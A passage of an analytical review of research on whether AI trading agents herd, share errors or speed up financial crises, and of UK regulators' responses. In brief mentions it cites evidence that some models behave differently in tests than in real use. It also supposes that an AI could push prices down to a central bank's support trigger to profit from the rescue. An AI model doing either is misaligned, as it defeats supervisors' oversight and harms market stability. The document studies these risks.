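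Herding accounts for only a small part of the gap because the human professionals rarely herded. In their March revision, Hansen and Lee (2026) used simulations to estimate how many of the human cascades were herding and how many were contrarian, because the 2009 study did not report enough detail to calculate this. They estimated that the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions when the price adjusted fully and 6% when it adjusted slowly. The AI agents never herded, and all their cascades were contrarian.

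The averages also combine very different results from individual models. When the price adjusted fully, Llama 3 followed its signal on both colours in 98% of decisions. Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in only 37% and 38%, less often than people did.

The agents seem to have avoided herding because they ignored what other traders knew. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, they valued the asset from the signal alone, at 70 for white and 30 for blue, regardless of earlier trades. In one round, the price stood at 61.77 after four purchases and one sale. The asset was worth about 96 to a trader who saw white and 83 to one who saw blue, so the best choice was to buy on either signal, but Claude 3.7 would have sold on blue. The same habit explains the contrarian trades. When the price had dropped to 15.52 in another round, two agents chose to buy even on blue, because they still valued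 the asset at 30. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, but here the explanations fit the choices.

Ignoring the other traders costs money, so a real firm would try to correct this behaviour. Hansen and Lee imitated such a correction by giving the agents extra guidance. In their abstract they describe it as guidance to maximise profit, but it was much more specific: they told each agent to follow the herd, regardless of its own signal, whenever theory favoured herding. With slow price adjustment, the agents then herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was the best choice in 82%. Nova Pro still never herded. Average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Telling agents to act as professional traders trained to maximise profits made little difference. The experiment therefore shows why a firm might train an AI to herd, but not that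 a profit-seeking AI will learn to do so by itself.

In the revised paper, Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets of 100 rounds, assuming that traders kept making choices in the same proportions. When the price adjusted slowly, agents given extra guidance usually brought it very close to the true value, with a final error of no more than 0.13 in three quarters of the runs. In the worst run the error was 99.99, because a few wrong early signals started a cascade in the wrong direction. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann fear this pattern of excellent results most of the time and an occasional disaster, though in this case herding causes it.

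Other experiments suggest that the aversion to herding depends on the task and the model. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), AI agents made recommendations after seeing what others had recommended. When the social cues were weak, the agents moved about nine times as far from their independent judgment as people had in an earlier experiment with music downloads. When the cues were strong, they moved about four times as far. The tasks differed enough that these multiples are only a rough guide. Models that reason step by step before answering were less susceptible. The type of task may matter because Hansen and Lee's agents could calculate a value from their signal, while these agents had no formula for making a recommendation. Choosing a share based on a company's story may be closer to making a recommendation.

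*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents in a simulated stock market with and without an instruction to tend to herd. With the instruction, agents running on the Qwen model switched to the most popular trading style sooner and on weaker evidence. The instruction had little consistent effect on the other models. An investor therefore cannot assume that one model's tendency to follow the crowd carries over to another.

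### Where the private signals come from

Haoyang Liu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, questioned how the game in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* applies to real markets in a conference discussion of the paper. Each trader in the game has private information, but almost everything a real AI system can read is public, so it is unclear what its private signal would be or what would count as not herding.

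The game draws each of the eight traders' signals separately. Each signal has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the chance that most of them are wrong is about 6%, and the chance that all eight are wrong is about one in 15,000. If eight firms instead ask the same model to read the same company report, they may all get the same answer. In that case, if the model is also wrong 30% of the time, the chance that all eight are wrong is 30%.

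Suppose the asset is worth 100, the model's answer is "bad news", and all eight firms follow it. With full price adjustment, the market maker would treat the eight sales as independent pieces of evidence and cut the price to about 0.11. Hansen and Lee's scoring would record eight traders following their private information and no herding, so it would show nothing wrong with the market.

Hansen and Lee say that monoculture is not their subject. In the 2025 version, they suggested that AI might make investors' reactions more varied because it relies on private information. The 2026 revision adds that if traders also use AI to interpret the news, their signals may become more alike and markets more correlated. This qualification matters because interpreting the news is one of the most obvious uses of a language model.

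Their experiment also produced correlated errors. Each simulated market used a single model for all its traders. When Hansen and Lee changed the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 sold on good news and bought on bad every time. The instructions explained the colours clearly, but the model apparently kept to the usual associations. Its agents made this mistake without needing to copy one another. The newer Claude 3.7 did not make it, and using several models in the same market would have limited its effect. Neither remedy would help if all the available models made the same error.

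Liu also objected that the human benchmark is more than 15 years old and that many investors will use AI alongside their own judgment instead of delegating decisions to it. Liu wondered, too, whether the finance professionals who help train language models might have taught them not to herd. The agents' explanations suggest a simpler cause, since they mostly leave out the other traders instead of considering their trades and deciding not to follow them. Liu accepted that AI herds less in these experiments, but questioned whether financial stability was the best framing for the result.

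### Models of a shared AI system

Firms could share a model's blind spots even if their forecasts differ. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) try to separate shared blind spots from similar forecasts. In their design, each AI trader turns market data into features, such as signs of momentum or stress, then weights those features to produce a forecast. A risk rule turns the forecast into a position. Two traders with the same features but different weights may disagree every day, yet neither can account for important information that the features leave out.

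Qiu and Han propose a test that compares two groups of traders with the same average disagreement in their forecasts, to within 5%. Only one group would share similar features. Both would trade through a long calm period and then a series of large shocks. Qiu and Han expect the groups to behave alike in the calm period, but the group with similar features to sell together under stress. They also expect the danger to begin well before the traders become identical.

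These are hypotheses, because the draft reports no results. Qiu and Han do prove an upper limit on the gap between two traders' forecasts, which depends on how much their features and weights differ. Sharing features lowers that limit but does not guarantee that traders will agree in a crisis, since their weights can still differ. Qiu and Han plan to fit the part of the model that covers trading costs and prices to market data, and to take the traders' characteristics from earlier research. They describe the cases with very similar features as extremes for stress testing, not as representations of today's markets.

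If their expectation is right, a supervisor could not judge the risk by comparing firms' forecasts or portfolios in normal times. The same problem applies to the FSB's hope that customised strategies will lower correlations. A supervisor could better test for the risk by running the firms' models through the same extreme scenarios and checking whether they fail in the same way.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee, who co-authored the herding experiment, assume that AI agents share a fault. In their model, part of each agent's loss comes from a failure of the common AI model, and part is independent of the other agents.

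Suppose the common failure has a 1% chance of happening and costs each agent 100, while the independent losses average 1. The expected loss per agent is then 2. Nagaraj and Lee look at the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. With a very large number of agents, that average is 21 per agent, because the common failure accounts for a fifth of those cases. Adding more agents does not reduce it. Without the common failure, it would fall towards 1 as the number of agents grew.

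The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows largely from its main assumption. If a failure hits every agent at the same time, adding agents cannot spread the risk. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann need evidence that real firms share such a failure, and evidence of how large it is. Nagaraj and Lee offer none. They say that all their parameters are illustrative, that none have been fitted to a real market, and that estimating them is an unsolved problem.

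In the version of their model where agents respond to one another, copying amplifies a shared error but does not create one. If each agent adds half of the other agents' average loss to its own, average losses double, and so does the damage from a common failure. Without a common failure, the response still makes losses larger, but the average loss of a very large group is no less predictable.

That changes if agents pay more attention to one another under stress. Suppose they share no model and their independent losses average 1. If each adds 20% of the others' average loss in calm periods, the average loss rises to 1.25. If each adds 80% under stress, it rises to 5. Buying AI from different suppliers would not prevent this. Nagaraj and Lee show that splitting the agents into separate groups would reduce the risk, provided that stress hits each group independently, but that seems unlikely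 in a general panic.

Hansen and Lee's agents herded little in calm conditions, but they never faced a panic, a margin call or a client demanding money back. The game therefore doesn't test whether they would follow other traders more closely in a crisis, which makes the low herding less reassuring.

### Evidence from real markets

There is little direct evidence from real markets. Meng and Chen (2026) make the most ambitious attempt to provide some in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, which has the same main title as the 2022 paper. They use the term "algorithmic herding", but the AI investors in their model make correlated errors rather than copying one another. Each receives a signal made up of the asset's true value, an error common to all AI systems and an error of its own.

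Meng and Chen add feedback, in which AI predictions move prices, prices affect the real value of the asset, and developers retrain the AI on the results. Common errors make prices more volatile, but they multiply losses only when this feedback is present. How much they multiply losses depends on how many institutions use AI, how similar their signals are, how strong the feedback is and how far trades move prices.

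Meng and Chen estimate these quantities from the quarterly filings in which large American investment managers list their shareholdings. The data cover 10,957 managers and 99.5 million holdings between 2013 and 2024. They put AI adoption at about 70%, signal similarity at 0.60 and feedback at 0.28, and conclude that AI makes losses in extreme events 18–54% larger.

That range is far less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. Meng and Chen infer the adoption figure from trends in how much institutions have converged, which could have other causes, such as the growth of index investing. They acknowledge that they have not isolated the causal effect of the feedback. The similarity figure is also easy to misread because, in their formula, a value of 0.60 means two investors' errors have a correlation of only 0.36 if the common and individual errors are equally large. That would still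 be a serious problem, since averaging across any number of firms could not reduce the error below 60% of a single firm's.

Meng and Chen's theory is also inconsistent about market depth, the market's ability to absorb trades without large price changes. They say that AI erodes it, but in their price equation each trade moves the price less as AI adoption rises, so the market becomes deeper.

Meng and Chen's most interesting test compares how widely returns vary within each group of investors. If AI users make the same errors in good times and bad, the spread of their returns should stay about the same in a crisis. If differences in borrowing drive the losses, the spread should widen as firms cut their positions at different speeds. Under stress, the spread was 1.41 times as large for investors who relied on human judgment and 1.08 times as large for the AI group, a change that was not statistically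 distinguishable from zero. This fits the monoculture argument. However, Meng and Chen note that the data contain few crises, and that quarterly filings miss a sell-off that lasts only days, like the one in August 2007. Most of the period also came before language models were in common use.

They mention the 12.4% fall in Japan's Nikkei share index on one day in August 2024 as an example of what correlated algorithms can do, but present no evidence that shared AI models caused it. Two studies provide limited evidence. According to Hansen and Lee, Qiang Cheng and colleagues used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on it enough to affect trading. Meng and Chen cite a finding by Bradshaw and colleagues that AI-generated financial analysis reduces the diversity of information. Together, the two studies make it plausible that investors act on increasingly similar advice, but they don't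 show that those investors make the same mistakes in a crisis. To test this, researchers would need to match firms' trades to the models behind them, and supervisors still have only patchy records of which firms use which models.

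## Would AI make crises faster, and should the authorities use it too?

Shared errors could explain why firms sell together, but not how quickly a sell-off would unfold or why a firm would sell assets it believed to be sound. Danielsson and Uthemann use a model of a run to address both questions in their 2025 paper.

### Two banks deciding whether to run

An example with two banks shows the basic logic. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. After a shock, each bank can stay in the market or run, and its result depends on what the other bank does.

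| This bank's choice | Other bank stays | Other bank runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | −10 |
| Run | 6 | −2 |

If a bank thinks the other bank will stay with probability q, staying is worth 20q − 10 on average and running is worth 8q − 2, so the bank should stay only if q is at least 2/3. Both banks staying and both banks running are stable outcomes, because in each case neither bank would gain by changing its choice alone.

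Suppose one bank's staff put q at 70% and the other's put it at 60%. The first bank stays and loses 10, while the second runs and gains 6. If both banks use an AI that gives them the same estimate, they make the same choice. Both stay at 70% and run at 60%, so a small change in one estimate moves their combined result from a gain of 20 to a loss of 4. If the AI can trade without a person's approval, this shift can happen very quickly.

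The banks also lose a total of 4 when they disagree, so the shared belief does not increase their loss in this panic. But it means no bank stays, and in a larger market, banks that stay slow the fall in prices.

### The 2025 model

Danielsson and Uthemann's model has a very large number of investors, a share μ of which are AI. The market's strength is θ, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ. An investor who runs gets 0. One who stays pays a cost c and receives b only if there is no crisis, for a net payoff of b − c without a crisis and −c with one. Nobody knows θ exactly, but each investor receives a noisy private signal of it.

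Investors run if their signal is below a cut-off. An investor at the cut-off thinks any share of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to run. The chance that the market survives is then θ, so staying is worth bθ − c on average. This is negative when θ is below c/b, so a crisis occurs whenever θ is below that level.

Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI gets more accurate signals than people do. As a result, nearly everyone stays just above the cut-off and nearly everyone runs just below it, though the cut-off itself does not move. AI can therefore absorb a moderate shock that would have frightened some human investors into selling, but amplify a slightly larger one. Danielsson and Uthemann expect less day-to-day volatility and worse extreme events.

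They also assume that AI systems rely more on common information, which they represent as a public signal that every investor sees. If this signal is accurate enough compared with investors' private signals, the same market can end in calm or in a run, depending on what investors expect of one another, as in the two-bank example. More accurate private signals make it less likely that both outcomes are possible, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to improve those signals too. They assume that AI improves the public signal more, but do not estimate how much either improves.

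Speed enters the model as the chance of getting out. A human who tries to run succeeds with probability p, while an AI always succeeds. A failed attempt leaves the money in the market, so slow investors make the market sturdier. The cut-off becomes:

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

If c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6, a market without AI has a crisis when its strength is below 0.30. The cut-off rises to 0.40 if half the investors are AI, and to 0.50 if all are. Faster investors can therefore cause a crisis in a market that would otherwise have avoided one.

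### Would the crisis itself be faster?

The model doesn't represent the passage of time, so it cannot show that a crisis would take minutes instead of days. Investors choose once, and everyone who gets out receives the same amount, whether they leave first or last. Danielsson and Uthemann base their forecast of faster crises on a separate argument, that each firm wants its AI to act before the others because the first to leave lose least. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when even simple trading programs made the crash worse by withdrawing from the market together. Most prices recovered the same afternoon, though, so a fast crash is not necessarily systemic.

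In the February 2025 column *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, Danielsson imagines a bank's AI acting before its chief executive can take a call from the central bank governor. That could only happen at a bank that lets AI act alone. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because AI agents could go rogue and human relationships are valuable. Traders have an interest in believing this, but Breeden also said in June 2026, in *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

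Danielsson does not think promises to keep people in control are credible, because firms that break them will save money and react faster. Breeden also thinks it is probably unrealistic to require a person to approve every action. The case that AI would make crises faster therefore depends heavily on how much authority firms give it, as well as on how quickly it works.

### An experiment with AI investors

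*Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests how AI investors behave in a run on a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can withdraw. Each investor who withdraws receives 1, but the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay them. Those who stay share what is left, multiplied by 2θ, where θ is the strength of the economy.

When θ is 0.6, staying yields 1.20 if nobody leaves but only about 0.79 if the other 29 all do. Staying breaks even when 20 of the others leave. Leaving is always best below a θ of 0.5, and staying is always best above about 0.77. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

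Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first kind were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, keeping a running score for each action and usually choosing the one with the higher score. They practised for 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. The second kind were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model now well behind the most advanced ones. These reasoned through the choice without practice.

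| Conditions | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default risk | All leave below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Split between leaving and staying in the middle range |
| θ known, fund may default | Keep leaving until θ is about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Noisy private signals, no default risk | Leave more often than theory predicts | Close to theory |

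With default risk, the fund's investments earn double with probability θ and otherwise pay nothing. The average return is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should not change behaviour. At a θ of 0.85, staying is worth 1.70 on average if nobody leaves and about 1.11 if all the others do. The Q-learning investors nevertheless stayed only once θ reached about 0.85.

This happens because each default lowers the program's score for staying. Once leaving has the higher score, the program seldom stays again, so the low score is seldom corrected. When Anand and colleagues reduced the loss in a default but kept the average return the same, the point at which investors began to stay fell by about 20 percentage points. More training did not solve the problem. At a θ of 0.8, investors first learned to stay, but those that gave more weight to recent results later drifted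 back to leaving.

These results support Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that AI systems can coordinate without communicating, and that they may coordinate on the bad outcome. But the Q-learning investors ran because they misjudged the market, whereas the AI that Danielsson and Uthemann describe runs because it judges the market accurately. A real firm also could not train its AI on half a million real runs, though training it in a simulation could produce the same bias.

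The language-model results weaken the claim that a shared model leads to shared behaviour. All 30 investors used the same model and instructions, with randomness set to a minimum, yet when θ was 0.55 some stayed and others left. Those who stayed expected the others to cooperate. Those who left expected caution, assumed that leaving and staying were equally likely, or planned for the worst. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between runs, which led the model to one of several reasonable arguments. In the two-bank example, the same AI could give one bank a figure of 70% and the other 60%.

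This is only partly reassuring. Some investors left when everyone would have done better by staying, and a supervisor could not easily have predicted how many. Wording also mattered, as fewer left when the instructions described an abstract choice without mentioning a fund. The experiment tested whether copies of a model form the same beliefs about one another. It could not test whether they all misjudge the same asset, which is the kind of correlated error at the centre of the monoculture argument, because the investors either knew the true θ or received signals with independent errors.

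When each language-model investor received a slightly different private signal of θ, they all reasoned that the others would follow a cut-off, and behaved much as the theory predicts. This result supports Danielsson and Uthemann's choice of model, but it counts against their prediction that common information helps AI to coordinate, because the investors coordinated worst when they all had exactly the same information. No investor could act before the others, so the experiment provides no evidence on speed.

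### From rejecting AI to recommending it

In 2022 Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann advised authorities to reject AI for system-wide control wherever the problems they listed arose. By 2025 Danielsson and Uthemann were urging authorities to develop their own AI, link it directly to firms' systems, and set up emergency liquidity support that starts automatically. They also want a register of the AI that firms use in critical functions. They argue that authorities are already losing an arms race with the private sector and that human deliberation may be too slow for an AI-driven crisis.

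Much of this advice is compatible with the 2022 paper. An authority can use AI to test a draft rule or look for signs of stress while its officials still make the decisions. A register gives AI no decisions to make and would help fill the gap in what supervisors know about firms' models. Anand and colleagues also want regulators to collect this information, including how firms train their AI.

The proposed direct links between the authorities' AI and firms' AI are harder to reconcile with the 2022 paper's warning that behaviour changes when someone tries to control it. An authority's AI would query firms' AI systems about how they would respond to an intervention, combine the answers, send the result back and repeat the process. A firm that knows its AI's answers will shape policy has a reason to make them suit its own interests. Even honest answers given in calm conditions may be a poor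 guide to a crisis.

Danielsson's February 2025 column contains the same tension. He notes that employers ask candidates for senior jobs how they would handle hypothetical cases, and writes, "We cannot do that with AI." He also advises caution about using AI to write stress-test scenarios, because it may invent answers where it lacks data. Yet he also recommends the links. An authority could partly avoid the problem by running a firm's system through a scenario and observing what it does, instead of asking it to predict its own behaviour. Someone would still have to think of the right scenario, and Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

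Of Danielsson and Uthemann's suggestions, federated learning fits the 2022 argument worst. In federated learning, firms train a model on their own confidential data and share the parameters but not the data. Danielsson and Uthemann think this would reduce firms' speed advantage and dampen procyclicality. But if firms use the shared parameters, their models will become more alike, which is how a risk monoculture develops. Buying the authority's AI from an outside supplier could have a similar effect. Danielsson acknowledges that outsourcing concentrates risk and can stop an authority's staff from developing their own skills.

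The two positions are consistent as long as the authority's AI only advises. But if crises unfold in minutes, officials will have little time to consider its advice and will be under pressure to let it act. This is the gradual transfer of decisions that the 2022 paper warned about. Danielsson and Uthemann's answer to the speed problem therefore makes the older problem of trust more serious, and they do not weigh the two problems against each other.

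### What automatic support would do to incentives

Automatic liquidity support does not require AI. A central bank could commit to lend or buy assets once prices had fallen by a stated amount. Such predictable support conflicts with the 2022 paper, in which Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann argued that officials stay vague on purpose to discourage banks from relying on a rescue.

In the two-bank example, suppose the central bank promises that a bank that stays alone will lose at most 4 instead of 10. To stay, each bank then needs to see only a one-in-three chance that the other will stay, down from two in three. If the promise limits the loss to less than 2, staying is best whatever the other bank does, so neither runs. A fully believed promise might therefore cost the central bank very little. Danielsson and Uthemann make the same point about AI, which they say would not pursue a strategy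 that pays off only if prices fall further than the central bank will allow.

But the promise also changes what banks do before the shock. If a bank doubles its position, it earns 20 instead of 10 when both banks stay, while its loss from staying alone is still 4. If many banks do this, the system becomes weaker and the central bank is more likely to have to pay. In *AI and financial stability*, slides for a December conference, Danielsson (2025) argues that a known trigger can keep this moral hazard low, but warns that firms could game a poorly designed one. For example, an AI might help push prices down to the trigger if it had already arranged to profit from the central bank's response.

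A central bank could reduce these incentives by charging a high rate, demanding good collateral and limiting how much it lends, but each condition makes the promise less reassuring to a bank deciding whether to run. Making the trigger partly random, a defence against gaming that the 2022 paper discusses, would have the same drawback. A price trigger also cannot distinguish a panic from a justified fall in prices. In the mutual fund experiment, investors ought to leave when θ is below 0.5, and support then would only keep money in a bad investment. The case for automatic support is strongest for lending against assets whose value is not in doubt, and much weaker for a general promise to stop prices falling.

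### The Treasury Committee and the Bank of England

British officials have taken up only part of this advice, and members of Parliament have accused them of moving too slowly. In February 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee began an inquiry into AI in financial services. That October Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told the inquiry that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet. He said, "our job at the moment is to monitor" (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

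In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reported that the committee wanted the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems. The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would give financial regulators oversight of their services.

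All three rejected the criticism, according to Financial Institutions News' *regulators reject treasury committees claims on wait and see approach* (2026). The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), dated 1 April, listed its surveys, meetings with firms and work with other authorities. Breeden wrote that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could grow rapidly. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and promised to include AI scenarios in the Bank's broader testing. She did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test, which it was still considering in October.

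The Bank was clearly doing more than waiting, but most of the work in the letter was research and monitoring, while the committee had asked for tests that would prepare firms. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, seemed to accept part of the Bank's defence. Insurance Journal quoted her saying the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent". She criticised the Treasury more strongly, for not using its powers over suppliers.

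Breeden's letter also mentioned the herding simulations, which became Project Logos in June. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare its AI portfolio managers with ones that follow fixed rules and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. The planned outputs are a working prototype and a report. The partners do not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

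The Bank already uses AI to help forecast economic growth and bank distress, and is exploring language models that would help supervisors extract data. In her June speech, Breeden suggested going further by using AI to build a "digital twin" of the financial system, which would simulate how firms react to one another. This is close to Danielsson and Uthemann's advice on building expertise. But neither the letter nor the speech proposes direct links to firms' AI or automatic liquidity support.

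Breeden is more open to market-wide kill switches than Danielsson, who argues that by the time an authority needs one, firms may depend so heavily on AI that switching it off would cause more disruption. She has also suggested using the simulations to explore giving trading agents public policy objectives alongside private ones. In the two-bank example, this might mean telling an agent to stay even when it expects the other bank to run. If the other bank did run, the agent's bank would lose 10 instead of 2, so it would have little reason to accept such an objective unless the same rule applied to its competitors.
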